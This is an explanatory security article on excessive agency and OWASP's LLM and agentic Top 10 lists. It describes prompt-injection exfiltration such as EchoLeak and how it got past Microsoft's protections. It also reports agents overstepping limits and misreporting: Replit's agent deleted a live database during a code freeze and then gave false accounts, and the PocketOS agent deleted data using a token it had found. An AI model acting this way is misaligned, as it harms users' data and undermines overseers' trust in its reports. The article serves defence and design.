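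The attacker worded the email like an ordinary business request, which got it past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection. Later, an employee asked Copilot a question about their work. Copilot's search brought the email into the context window along with the employee's confidential files. The model followed the email's instructions and put confidential data into a web address, which it included in its answer as the location of an image.

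The chat window then tried to load the image automatically by requesting its web address, and this request would carry the data with it. The attack got around two further Microsoft protections at this stage. The first removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed links written in a less common notation. The second let the chat window load images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other web pages on request, so the attacker routed the image request through it.

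Reports call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to click a link or open an attachment, only ask Copilot a question in the normal course of using it. Aim Labs built a working version in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw on its own servers in May. When the details became public in June, there was no evidence that anyone had used it against real victims. Reddy and Gujral worked from public information and did not reproduce the attack.

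EchoLeak has been described as the first case of its kind in a production system, which is true only if "of its kind" means that the user didn't have to click anything. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024, that let a phishing email make the assistant search the inbox and hide the results in a link. The data was sent out only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

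EchoLeak shows that an agent's output can cause actions that aren't on its list of tools. The software that displays an answer may also take actions, such as loading an image, and developers have to include those in any assessment. The difference between reading and writing still matters, because the attack didn't let the outsider change or delete the employee's files.

Sotiropoulos includes an "EchoLeak Variant" in his slides to illustrate how an attacker can change an agent's goal. In this version, a user asks Copilot to summarise an email thread, and a hidden instruction leads it to send earlier emails and attachments to an outsider. The variant is a reasonable example of what an email agent might do, but it differs from the real EchoLeak attack (CVE-2025-32711), which didn't need an agent that could send email.

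In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send emails without approval if they went to the user's own inbox. These emails could contain images from outside websites, and opening the email could send data to an attacker in an image's web address. The data could include links for downloading the user's files without logging in.

### Three conditions for data theft

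Willison proposes a simple test for this kind of risk, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can steal data from an agent that has all of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry the data.

The test is useful because developers can apply it without guessing how a particular model will respond to a particular email. They can look for the three conditions in the design and remove at least one. Willison thinks the outward channel usually takes the least work to remove, but it can also be the hardest to recognise. In EchoLeak it was an image, and in the Supabase demonstration it was a row in a database table that the attacker could read.

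OpenAI has taken this approach with Lockdown Mode, which it began offering to ChatGPT users in June 2026. The mode limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI acknowledges that planted instructions can still reach the model and affect its answers.

That remaining effect matters more when the agent can change things. The three conditions describe theft, but an attacker who only wants to destroy data needs neither access to private information nor a way to receive it. Suppose the bicycle firm had a second agent that read customers' cancellation notes and deleted the matching orders, without access to names, addresses or outside systems. It would pass Willison's test, but a note claiming that every order before June had been cancelled might still lead it to delete them all.

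Sotiropoulos gives the example of a crafted request that tricks an agent into treating valid records as old and deleting them. The agent then emails a summary and the affected data to an outsider. Removing the email tool would prevent the leak but not the deletion.

Untrusted content and a tool that can change or delete something of value are enough for sabotage. OpenAI's resignation email test involved both, and the email contained no secrets. The bicycle firm's assistant has both and also meets Willison's three conditions. If the developer removed `send_email`, a stranger's message could still lead the assistant to call `delete_customer`.

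## Excessive agency: too many functions, permissions or freedoms

The bicycle firm's unneeded `delete_customer` tool is an example of what OWASP calls excessive agency. OWASP's 2025 entry defines this as the vulnerability that allows a model's "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" to lead to damaging actions, whatever caused the model to malfunction.

The possible causes include a harmless but badly worded prompt, a model that performs poorly, and prompt injection. The injected text may come from a user, a compromised tool or another agent in the same system. If the assistant deletes Ines Duarte's record, the firm loses the same data whether a stranger requested the deletion by email or the model confused her with another customer.

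The definition leaves the cause open, so a tester can find excessive agency without attacking the model. HackerDNA (2026), in *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, gives the example of a feature that only reads data but logs in with an account that can also write. A tester can report that from the configuration alone. HackerDNA, which sells security training, says over-privileged accounts like this are what its testers encounter most often. Google's guidance for app developers, Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, also attributes the problem to the scope of the permitted actions, rather than to the model taking actions at all.

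### Three root causes

Excessive functionality means that a tool can do things the task doesn't require. In one of OWASP's examples, a developer wants an agent to read documents and picks a ready-made tool that can also modify and delete them. In another, a developer replaces a trial tool with a better one but forgets to remove the first. In a third, a tool meant to run a single system command doesn't block others. OWASP's mail summariser also has excessive functionality, because it can send messages.

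Excessive permissions are rights that a tool's account has but the tool doesn't need. In OWASP's example, a tool meant to read data uses a login that can also change and delete records. If the tool's code contains only SELECT commands, those extra rights normally go unused. They matter if the code has a flaw, like the surname query that broke on O'Brien, or if another program obtains the login.

An agent has excessive autonomy when it can take a high-impact action that nobody independently checks. OWASP describes a tool that deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm. The mail summariser can likewise send messages its owner has never seen.

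OWASP offers a separate fix for each cause for the mail summariser. The developer can choose a tool that only reads mail, connect it through an OAuth grant with a read-only scope, or make the user press "send" on every draft. Any of these could stop a planted email from making the summariser mail out the user's secrets, but they fail in different ways. If a software update added a sending function to the tool, for instance, the mail service would still block sending under a read-only grant.

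A single action can involve all three causes. At the bicycle firm, the delete tool is an unnecessary function, the DELETE right is an unnecessary permission, and the assistant can use both without the manager's consent. If a developer removes only the tool, the role `support_agent` still has the right to delete every customer record.

### How it differs from prompt injection and improper output handling

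Prompt injection can trigger the damage that excessive agency allows, but either problem can exist without the other. A stranger can mislead a chatbot that has no tools. An agent that reads nothing written by outsiders can still have far more database rights than it needs, in which case the main risk is the model's own mistakes.

OWASP lists improper output handling separately. This entry covers software that passes on a model's output without enough checking. HackerDNA's examples include generated SQL that a program pastes into a database query and generated text that a browser runs as code. The bicycle firm's surname search would have this flaw until the developer switched to a parameterized query.

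A harmful call to `delete_customer` that is correctly written needs a different remedy from a malformed one. The remedy is to remove the tool and the agent's permission to delete customers. A developer can ask whether an action would still do harm if every character in the call were correct. If so, the developer can look for the problem in the agent's tools, permissions and autonomy.

OWASP's own advice slightly blurs the distinction between excessive agency and improper output handling. The numbered 2025 entry on OWASP's main site lists eight measures against excessive agency, and the last, sanitising the model's inputs and outputs, is also a standard defence against improper output handling. EchoLeak, the Microsoft Copilot flaw, is also hard to classify because it depended on both broad access to files and a chat window that loaded images automatically. According to Invicti, the 2026 entry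 on output handling explicitly covers software that loads images this way.

### From eighth place to third

Excessive agency has been in all three editions of the list, as LLM08 in 2023, LLM06 in 2025 and LLM03 in August 2026.

The first version, OWASP's *LLM08*, listed the same three causes and nearly the same examples. It recommended that a person approve all of an agent's actions, while the 2025 version recommends this only for high-impact actions. The change makes the advice easier to follow, but developers now have to decide which actions have a high impact. In *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the security testing firm Citadelo (2026) suggests counting sending, deleting, paying, deploying code and changing permissions. By that standard, a clerk at the bicycle firm would have to approve every reply the agent sends to a customer.

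OWASP also changed the mail attack in its example. In 2023 the planted email made the assistant send spam from its owner's account, while in 2025 it made the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. The 2025 entry also added manipulation by other agents.

Jeremy London of Keeper Security, quoted by ReversingLabs, attributes Excessive Agency's climb to third place to how companies now use language models. He says most early applications were chat interfaces or tools that carried out a single step, but by 2026 agents with memory, file access and several steps to complete had become the norm. Invicti reports that practitioners' votes and the incident data both supported the move. It also calls this the biggest climb on the list, but by its own figures Excessive Agency rose three places while Unbounded Consumption, the entry on runaway computing costs, rose four.

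The advice has changed much less than the ranking. Citadelo compared the two editions and found that the measures against excessive agency were largely the same, although the whole document had grown from 46 pages to 122. The definition and causes that Infosecurity Magazine reports from the 2026 edition also match the earlier ones. According to Invicti, the entry now refers readers to OWASP's list for agentic applications when the model acts in its own right rather than just as a component of a larger program.

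Citadelo's description of the 2026 advice centres on delegated permissions. The mail summariser it describes gets its access from the person who asks for the summary. If the tool uses a general account instead, an attacker who misleads the model might be able to send mail as any user. Since 2023, OWASP has recommended acting with the individual user's access, but this is harder to do in systems with several agents.

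O'Reilly's *Who Authorized That?* describes an agent that receives a user's access token and hands part of the job to a second agent, which starts a third. At each step the agents either reuse the original token, which allows more than the smaller job requires, or work without one, so nobody can trace the action back to the user. If the bicycle firm's assistant gave the clerk's token to another agent to look up a parcel, that agent could also edit customer records. A token that lasted a few minutes and gave read access to only one tracking number would be enough.

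### Deletions without an attacker

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a service whose AI agent builds software from instructions in ordinary language. Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). On the ninth day of his test, he found that the agent had deleted a live company database.

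Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that a "code and action freeze" was in force to protect live systems. The agent's instructions included the words "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had wiped the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

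Those figures come from the agent's answer, and some of its other answers were false. It told Lemkin that he couldn't roll back the database because it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried anyway, and LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces his 18 July post saying that the rollback had worked. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page also mentions fabricated test results and fake data. A model's explanation of what it did is generated text, so an investigator shouldn't treat it as a log or a confession.

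Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, provided better evidence for the deletion when he publicly confirmed that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database. He wrote that this "should never be possible". Replit began separating development databases from production ones automatically.

In OWASP's terms, the agent had excessive permissions because it could write to live data while doing development work. It also had excessive autonomy because nothing outside the model required it to get approval before running a destructive command. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in the model's context window, so the database still accepted the agent's commands. He could have enforced it by revoking the agent's write access to the database until he was ready to continue.

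A similar accident happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, blamed a programming agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The agent deleted the production database and its backups in a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*.

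A post on Bubbles, a site that collects technology news, describes an agent that deleted live data when it was supposed to be working in staging, a copy of the system that developers use for tests. The agent ran into a problem with its login details and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume on Railway. It used a token it found in a file unrelated to its task. The token was created for adding and removing web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting production volumes and didn't ask for confirmation. The volume's backups were lost too, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

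Railway's first messages suggested that PocketOS's data was gone, but Railway later restored it and extended an existing policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Railway's recovery work confirms that the deletion happened, but the account of what the agent was trying to do comes mainly from Crane.

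The PocketOS case shows that reviewers can't learn everything an agent can do from its list of tools, because the token wasn't on any such list. An agent that can read files and send requests has, in effect, the permissions of every password and token in those files. Mend.io (2026) warns in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that companies can't limit the permissions of AI components they haven't catalogued, and the same applies to credentials they have forgotten.

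Neither case involved an attacker, as far as the reports show. Mend.io, which sells security software, interprets OWASP's incident data as evidence that the most expensive AI failures involve no attacker. But the data it cites ranks types of failure by how often they appear in incident databases, not by cost.

### New permissions for the support assistant

OWASP's advice draws on two principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Least privilege means that every program and user has only the access rights its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder valued this mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, so it applies to mistakes by agents such as Replit's as much as to attacks. Complete mediation means that the system checks whether every access to every object is authorized. OWASP applies both principles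 to agents and recommends that the system receiving a request decide whether to allow it, because a model can't be relied on to make that decision.

The bicycle firm's first step is to remove `delete_customer`. OWASP then recommends replacing broad tools with narrower ones. The firm doesn't have the broadest kind of database tool, which would run any SQL the model writes. But `send_email` accepts any address, and `update_customer` can change any field of any customer's record.

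In a narrower design, ordinary code takes one new message at a time and looks for a customer whose stored email address matches the sender's. It then starts the model with a fresh context window containing only that message, and every tool works only for that customer.

| Old tool | Replacement | What the model can no longer choose |
|---|---|---|
| `read_mailbox` | `read_message` returns the current message | Other people's messages and old mail |
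| `find_customer` | `get_sender_record` returns the sender's record and orders | Which customer to look up |
| `update_customer` | `update_contact` changes the sender's phone number or postal address | Which customer or other fields to change |
| `send_email` | `reply` sends a text to the customer's stored email address | Who receives the message |
| `delete_customer` | None | Whether to delete anything |

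These limits depend on one another. If the developer had replaced only `send_email`, the model could still look up other people, so a stranger could write in, ask for Ines Duarte's address and receive it in the reply. Replying to the stored address is safer than replying to the address in the email because a sender can specify a separate address for replies.

A read-only mail scope is enough for OWASP's summariser, but this assistant also has to send replies. The developer can still give the agent's program read-only access and let a small separate program send the mail. The second program accepts only a message ID and the reply text, and looks up the recipient itself. Someone who stole the agent's credentials could then read the mailbox but couldn't send mail from it.

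The database needs the same treatment. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, an administrator can grant rights on individual columns:

```
REVOKE ALL ON customers, orders FROM support_agent;

GRANT SELECT (customer_id, surname, email, phone, address)
  ON customers TO support_agent;

GRANT SELECT (order_id, customer_id, status, dispatch_date)
  ON orders TO support_agent;

GRANT UPDATE (phone, address)
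  ON customers TO support_agent;
```

The first command removes all the role's previous rights, including DELETE. The second lets the role read five columns of the customer table, but not others, such as private staff notes. The third lets it read the order details a customer might ask about, but no command lets it change an order. The last lets it change phone numbers and postal addresses.

The role can read email addresses but can't change them. The software identifies senders by their stored email address, so anyone who could change that address could take over the record. Customers with a new email address will have to wait for a clerk to update it.

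These grants still cover every row. A single faulty UPDATE could give all the firm's customers the same postal address. Row-level security, the feature that the agent in the Supabase demonstration was exempt from, can close this gap:

```
ALTER TABLE customers ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY current_customer ON customers
  TO support_agent
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::int);
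```

Before each tool call, the software sets `app.customer_id` to the number of the customer who wrote in, such as 2093. The database then behaves as if the table contained only record 2093. The orders table needs a similar policy, and the clerks' own logins need one too, because PostgreSQL hides every row from ordinary roles that have no policy.

The protection fails if the model can write its own SQL, because a role can change a setting like `app.customer_id` for itself. This is a good reason to follow OWASP's advice against open-ended tools. The narrow tools let the model supply only a phone number or a postal address, and fixed code does the rest.

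This design is stricter than OWASP's advice to act as the individual user, who in this case is the clerk. An assistant with the clerk's rights couldn't have deleted Ines Duarte's record, but a planted email could have led it to change someone else's address. Tying each run to the customer who wrote the message also prevents that change.

Complete mediation also covers the firm's business rules. For example, the manager may have to approve any address change while a parcel is on its way. If the developer puts this rule in the assistant's standing instructions, it has the same weakness as Lemkin's freeze. The developer can instead put it in a database trigger, which is code that the database runs whenever someone tries to change a record. The trigger checks the customer's orders and blocks any unapproved address change while a parcel is on its way, whatever the model generates in response to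 the email.

Another useful measure, which isn't on OWASP's list, is to limit the addresses an agent can email. The `reply` tool already does this by allowing only one address. An agent that writes to suppliers or colleagues could have a list of permitted recipients, kept where the agent can't edit it. The list stops mail to a stranger's address, but it doesn't help if an attacker has taken over an account on the list.

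Row limits suit agents that have to change many records, such as one that deletes cancelled orders. The software can run each command provisionally, count the affected rows and undo the command if there are more than, say, five. If the agent wrongly concluded that every order before June had been cancelled, the limit would stop it from deleting them all at once. It could still delete them in small batches, but a daily limit would cap the total.

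The bicycle firm could keep its backups out of the assistant's reach by copying its database each night to storage whose password isn't on any machine the assistant uses. A delay before deletions become final, like Railway's 48 hours, gives people time to notice and reverse a mistake, even if the latest backup is a day old.

### Why logs and rate limits come too late

OWASP lists logging and rate limits separately, as measures that can reduce the damage from excessive agency but don't prevent it. A log records actions the agent has already taken. A rate limit caps how many actions the agent can take in a given time, but still allows harmful actions up to that cap.

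How much rate limits and logging help depends on how the damage builds up. Spam does harm through volume, so a limit of twenty messages an hour would have prevented most of the damage in OWASP's 2023 example. The theft in the 2025 example may need only one message with a long body. OWASP recommends a rate limit on sending in both cases, but it helps much less in the second. PocketOS lost its data to a single request, which no sensible rate limit would have blocked, and the deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to read a log and intervene.

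A log can still save a firm a lot of work after an error. If the bicycle firm discovers that its assistant has been mixing up postal addresses, a record of every change and the message that prompted it lets the clerk restore the correct addresses without losing a week of new orders. Monitoring can also catch slow, repeated errors like this one in time to limit the damage.

### What the assistant can still get wrong

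With its new permissions, the assistant can still send email and change addresses, as its job requires. The impostor who wants Ines Duarte's parcel could still succeed by faking her email address, since the software would match that address to record 2093. The reply would at least go to the real Ines Duarte, and could contain a link she has to click before the new address takes effect.

The text of a reply is harder to restrict. Limits on database permissions and recipients wouldn't stop the model from writing a reply that includes the wrong delivery date or a refund the firm doesn't offer. If the assistant later gained access to tracking data, an instruction planted in a courier's tracking note could cause the same errors.

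It isn't clear whether any of this still counts as excessive agency. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* describes the risk as more functionality, permissions or autonomy than necessary, and the assistant now has only the functions and rights its task requires. But what is necessary depends on how the firm describes the task. If the developer had written "manage customer records" instead of "correct contact details", the delete tool would have looked necessary too. Firms therefore have to question the task as well as the permissions. For example, the bicycle firm might decide that customers should change their own addresses on its website and that the assistant should only send them the link.

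All these restrictions make the assistant less useful. It can't help people who write from an unknown address, including everyone with a question before their first order. It can't tell the warehouse about a problem or look at last month's correspondence. These messages go back to the clerk, and if there are enough of them, the firm may doubt that the assistant is worth having. The firm could relax some limits without much risk, for instance by letting the assistant answer strangers' product questions without access to customer records.

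Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to the whole approach. He tells ReversingLabs that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency", directed at the right things. He argues that an AI system can find and repair its own security gaps only if it has enough freedom, and that restricting it will leave companies with a less capable and less secure system. He also points out that an agent generates its behaviour anew on each run, so nobody can review it in advance the way they review ordinary code. He would rather detect failures quickly, find their causes and let the system adapt.

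His point about reviewing behaviour in advance is a fair criticism of elaborate approval steps, but it works less well against simple permissions, which don't require anyone to predict what the agent will do. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login software, similarly says in the same article that permissions can be deterministic even though the model isn't. An agent that can reach only one record does little harm when someone fools it. Learning from failures also requires the firm to survive the first one, and a failure such as leaking a home address may be impossible to undo.

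Maccherone has a stronger case with programming agents, because their developers can't list every file and command that a repair will need. Replit's solution suggests that these agents can keep most of their freedom if they have wide permissions in a development copy, where replacing a deleted database takes a few minutes, and none in the live system. PocketOS also had a separate staging environment, but its agent could read a token that worked in production.

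## OWASP's ten risk categories for agent-based applications

Excessive agency is a single entry in OWASP's list for language-model applications, but it has to cover both a mail summariser that can send messages and a programming agent that deletes a company's database. OWASP launched a second list, for agents, with the post *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. In it, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write that the project had already discussed excessive agency but felt it had to go deeper. In their view, chatbots had turned within a single year into agents that plan, act and coordinate.

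### Where the two lists divide

According to *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a guide by the security vendor Cycode, the older list treats the model as something that receives input and produces output. The newer list covers software in which the model acts on other systems using tools, memory and delegated authority.

Suppose a stranger's email leads the bicycle firm's assistant to put a false address in record 2093. The older list focuses on how the email steered the model and why the assistant could change that record. The newer list also covers what happens afterwards. The assistant may treat the address as fact the following week, the courier's agent may print it on a label, and the clerk may approve a replacement parcel because the assistant reports having checked the address.

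The two lists overlap. The older list's entry on excessive agency already included a mail assistant that searches an inbox and forwards what it finds. According to OWASP's announcement, it intends to keep both lists, and the 2026 edition of the older one includes a mapping to the newer one. Cycode also mentions a third list, for connections that agents make through the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

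OWASP calls one category "Agent Behavior Hijacking" in its December 2025 press release and "Agent Goal Hijack" in the launch post. Sotiropoulos uses both names in his January 2026 slides, which include a summary table still marked "Release Candidate".

### ASI01: Agent Goal Hijack

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, applies the code "goal hijack" when content from an attacker redirects an agent's objective, decisions or path of action.

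Sotiropoulos explains that attackers can redirect agents because agents interpret text as intent. An attacker can hide a new goal in a PDF, an email, a retrieved document or another agent's output, and a short instruction can change the whole plan. Nothing forces the model to follow the user's original request, which is only one sentence among many in the context window.

Goal hijacks (ASI01) usually happen through prompt injection, but the two terms aren't interchangeable. The case of the job applicant who accidentally triggered a hidden instruction counts as prompt injection under OWASP's definition. But nobody had attacked anything, so the registry's rule for ASI01 wouldn't apply.

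A hijacked agent can still finish its original task. If the assistant answers all thirty customers correctly but also sends Ines Duarte's address to a stranger, the attacker has redirected its actions. A firm that tests only whether customers received good answers will miss the attack.

Sotiropoulos recommends "intent firewalls", prompt sanitisation and signed goals, but his slides don't define these terms. A signed goal would presumably carry a cryptographic signature, which would let the software confirm that nobody had altered the clerk's request. That would be useful if the request passed through several agents, but a signature can't make the model follow the request. An intent firewall would presumably compare each proposed action with the user's request. If another language model makes that comparison after reading the same email, the email may mislead that model too.

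His advice on EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that leaked data through an image address, is more familiar. It includes least privilege adapted to agents, content validation, monitoring and separation of duties. The bicycle firm separates duties by using a small program to look up the recipient and send replies, so the program that reads strangers' mail can't send any.

### ASI02: Tool Misuse and Exploitation

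An agent can also do harm with a tool that works properly. According to Galileo's *OWASP ASI02*, a vendor's explanation of the entry, the agent stays within its authorised privileges but uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way. The cause may be prompt injection, an ambiguous instruction or careless delegation. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* similarly warns that an agent can be "working as designed" while taking harmful steps.

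Sotiropoulos uses this category for his example of the agent that deletes valid records as "old" and emails them to an outsider. The tool accepts commands such as "clean old items and provide a summary", and the agent's permissions allow every step.

The weak point is the word "old". Suppose the bicycle firm's manager wants the assistant to clear out orders more than seven years old, and a stranger's email claims that anything dispatched before June is now old. The tool might turn the request into this command:

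```
DELETE FROM orders
WHERE dispatch_date < '2026-06-01';
```

The manager's version would differ only in the date. A database that checks whether the role may delete orders will accept both.

| Step | Permission that the system checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the email with the false definition of "old" | May this account read the mailbox? | Yes |
| It asks the tool to clean old orders | May this role delete orders? | Yes |
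| The tool returns a summary with the deleted rows | May this agent see orders? | Yes |
| The agent emails the summary to an outside address | May this account send mail? | Yes |

Each check covers one action, but the harm comes from the meaning of a word and the order of the steps. The developer can write the seven-year limit into the tool's code, so the model can start the cleaning but can't choose the date. Separate code can also track the run and block emails to outside recipients once the agent has read customer records.

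OWASP's volunteers disagreed about how much of this belonged in the entry. *Update ASI02_Tool_Misuse_and_Exploitation .md*, the discussion of an early draft by Mukherjee and Goodman, includes the example of an agent that reads a database, exports a file and emails it to an outside domain. A reviewer thought it belonged under identity and privilege abuse, and someone replied agreeing to remove it. The idea seems to have survived, because Galileo's account of the entry mentions misuse through chaining.

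Another reviewer objected that an email summariser with rights to delete and send was just a classic permissions problem. The reply was that it was "ABSOLUTELY a permissions problem", but belonged at the top of the examples because it was one of the biggest issues with tool use. That seems right to me. Unnecessary permissions are more dangerous in an agent because the model can use ones that a fixed program never would.

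According to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, OWASP's measures against ASI02 include least privilege for tools, approval of individual actions, sandboxes and egress controls. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a program can affect. Egress controls limit where data can go. For example, the bicycle firm's `reply` tool writes only to the customer's stored address.

### ASI03: Identity and Privilege Abuse

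Sotiropoulos describes this category as an agent inheriting more authority than it should have. In his example, a programming assistant holds a powerful token for GitHub, the site where many companies store their code. When the assistant passes a task to a coordinating agent with fewer rights, it accidentally passes the token too. An attacker then sends the coordinating agent a crafted request, and the agent uses the token to delete a private code repository or make it public.

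The damage occurred because the coordinating agent received the attacker's request and also had the token, which it should never have had. The programming assistant needed the token but wasn't open to the attacker's request. A review of each agent on its own could have missed the problem.

A firm can create a similar problem with just one agent. PointGuard AI's glossary entry *OWASP ASI03* lists agents that keep credentials or session data in memory and misuse them later. For example, the bicycle firm's manager might paste an administrator's password into a request to fix an urgent problem. If the assistant saves notes between sessions, the password may still be available when it handles strangers' mail the next day.

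PointGuard AI traces the category to identity systems built around human users. If an agent has no identity of its own, administrators can't properly limit its rights, and investigators can't distinguish its actions from those of the person whose login it used. Sotiropoulos recommends tokens tied to one workflow and continuous authorisation throughout the task, instead of a single check at the start. He describes the standards for agent identity as emerging but immature.

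Under the draft discussion of ASI02, a case is tool misuse if one agent persuades another to do something the second was already authorised to do, and identity abuse if the first agent succeeds by using a false identity or a forged token. When both happen, the identity breach counts as the main cause if it made the misuse possible.

By this test, the classic confused deputy is tool misuse. The compiler at Tymshare used its own valid licence to overwrite the billing file, and the customer didn't impersonate anyone. Mukherjee and Goodman accordingly listed a "Cross-Agent Confused Deputy" under ASI02. But PointGuard AI puts the confused deputy under ASI03, and Sotiropoulos uses the term there for the agent with the inherited token. Readers therefore can't infer an incident's OWASP category from the term "confused deputy attack".

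### The other seven categories

Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) covers risks from components that an agent gets from third parties. In September 2025, security researchers reported that postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email, was secretly copying outgoing messages to an outside address. Earlier versions had sent the mail without copying it. The attack needed no prompt injection, because the server copied messages even when the model called the tool with the right recipient and text and the email arrived as expected.

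Making the model resistant to planted instructions would not have reduced the leak. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists content-hash pinning and signed manifests among the controls for this category. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, so a firm can record the hash of the version it has reviewed and refuse to run any other. Pinning would have kept existing users of postmark-mcp on a harmless version, but it wouldn't have helped a firm that installed the server after the change and pinned the malicious version without reading it.

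In Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05), the agent writes or runs a harmful program. Sotiropoulos cites a case in which security researchers sent Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, to a web page containing an instruction to download and run a script. Auto-GPT ran the script inside a container, a kind of sandbox, but a configuration error let the script escape and run on the host machine. The bicycle firm's assistant can't run programs, so it avoids this risk as long as nobody gives it a general-purpose tool.

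Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) covers false information that stays with the agent. In Sotiropoulos's example, text planted in the long-term memory of Google's Gemini leads to wrong answers weeks later. He points out that companies increasingly adapt agents by adding to their memory instead of retraining the model. Retraining usually happens in a controlled setting, but memory can change while the agent is handling a customer's email. He advises isolating memory and validating text before storing it.

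Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) concerns the messages agents exchange when a firm divides work between them. An attacker can register a fake agent with a description copied from a real one, then receive and alter instructions meant for the real agent. If the bicycle firm's assistant took messages from a warehouse agent, each message would need a signature to show where it came from, though the signature wouldn't show whether a customer's note had misled the warehouse agent.

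Cascading Failures (ASI08) begin with one error that other agents accept and build on. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a security agent that mistakes ordinary network traffic for an attack, causing other agents to shut down healthy systems. His explanation of how such failures arise repeats the text for memory poisoning almost word for word, presumably by mistake, but in his example the other agents do damage because they treat an alert as established fact. Limits on how much each agent can affect would contain the damage.

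In Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09), the attack works through a person who trusts the agent. For example, a finance worker might approve a fraudulent payment because an assistant reports that it has verified the policy requirements, when a poisoned memory has distorted the check. The firm required human approval, but the worker relied on information from the system that the approval was supposed to control.

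Rogue Agents (ASI10) are agents that depart from their intended purpose and act like an insider working against the firm. The cause may be repeated injections, a compromised component or gradual changes in behaviour. This category is the hardest to apply because a harmful action may look the same whether it comes from a lasting change in the agent or a single bad prediction.

### The same incidents under both lists

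Five cases show how the lists overlap. Sotiropoulos and colleagues assign EchoLeak to ASI01 and the Replit deletion to ASI10. I assigned the other agentic codes below based on my reading of the decision rules in *The Agent Incident Registry*. The table lists the LLM entries by name because their numbers change between editions.

| Case | LLM Top 10 | Agentic Top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure, Improper Output Handling | ASI01 |
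| Supabase demonstration | Prompt Injection, Excessive Agency | ASI01, ASI02, arguably ASI03 |
| Replit deletion | Excessive Agency | ASI10, or ASI02 by the registry's rules |
| PocketOS deletion | Excessive Agency | ASI03 |
| postmark-mcp | Supply Chain | ASI04 |

The older list is more informative about EchoLeak. Its Improper Output Handling category points developers to the chat window that loaded the image, while ASI01 covers only the email that redirected Copilot.

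The Supabase demonstration fits ASI01 because a support ticket redirected the agent, and ASI02 because the agent used a legitimate database tool within its permissions. Whether it also fits ASI03 is debatable. The agent's role was exempt from the rules that limit which rows a login may read, so a customer gained access through someone else's privileges, but nobody stole or forged an identity.

For PocketOS, by contrast, the newer list has a more exact category than the older one, which has only a broad entry. The agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises ASI03 as covering agents that unintentionally reuse or leak inherited access, which is close to what happened. A draft of the entry revised by Kellen Carl defined it as the exploitation of trust and delegation between agents. PocketOS doesn't fit that definition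 well, because the reports mention neither an attacker nor a second agent.

The Replit case is the most contentious. Sotiropoulos describes an agent that invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. This meets the registry's rule for tool misuse, whatever the agent's reason, because it had write access to the live database and used it destructively. The agent's behaviour also resembles that of an insider acting against the firm, but the misleading answers don't settle whether it was acting that way. In another slide, Sotiropoulos warns against interpreting "deceptive" behaviour like the plot of a *Terminator* film, and links made-up answers to the emphasis on always supplying an answer.

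How a firm classifies an incident affects what it does next. It might monitor the agent's behaviour for signs of drift if it calls the agent rogue, or remove the agent's write access if it calls the incident tool misuse or excessive agency.

OWASP's own examples also cross category boundaries. Sotiropoulos illustrates ASI04 with a GitHub tool whose output an attacker has manipulated to suggest further steps, which the agent carries out with its own credentials. In the registry, ASI04 covers only components that are hostile, compromised or tampered with. If the GitHub tool is genuine and merely returns an attacker's text, the case looks more like a goal hijack, with the same structure as the Supabase demonstration.

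### Whether the overlap is a fault

Incidents commonly fall into more than one category. *The Agent Incident Registry* found that 451 of its records fell within the scope of the agentic list, and gave them 964 codes in total. About 78% of those records (350) had more than one code. The registry deliberately allows several codes per record, so this overlap doesn't prove that the categories are badly drawn.

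One incident can fall into several categories, mainly because they describe different parts of the same event. ASI01 (goal hijack) concerns how an attacker gains influence, ASI02 what the agent does with its tools, ASI03 whose authority it uses, and ASI08 how far the damage spreads. A single email can involve all four. If OWASP forced each incident into one category, a firm that filed the Supabase demonstration under goal hijack might try to filter its tickets but leave the database role unchanged.

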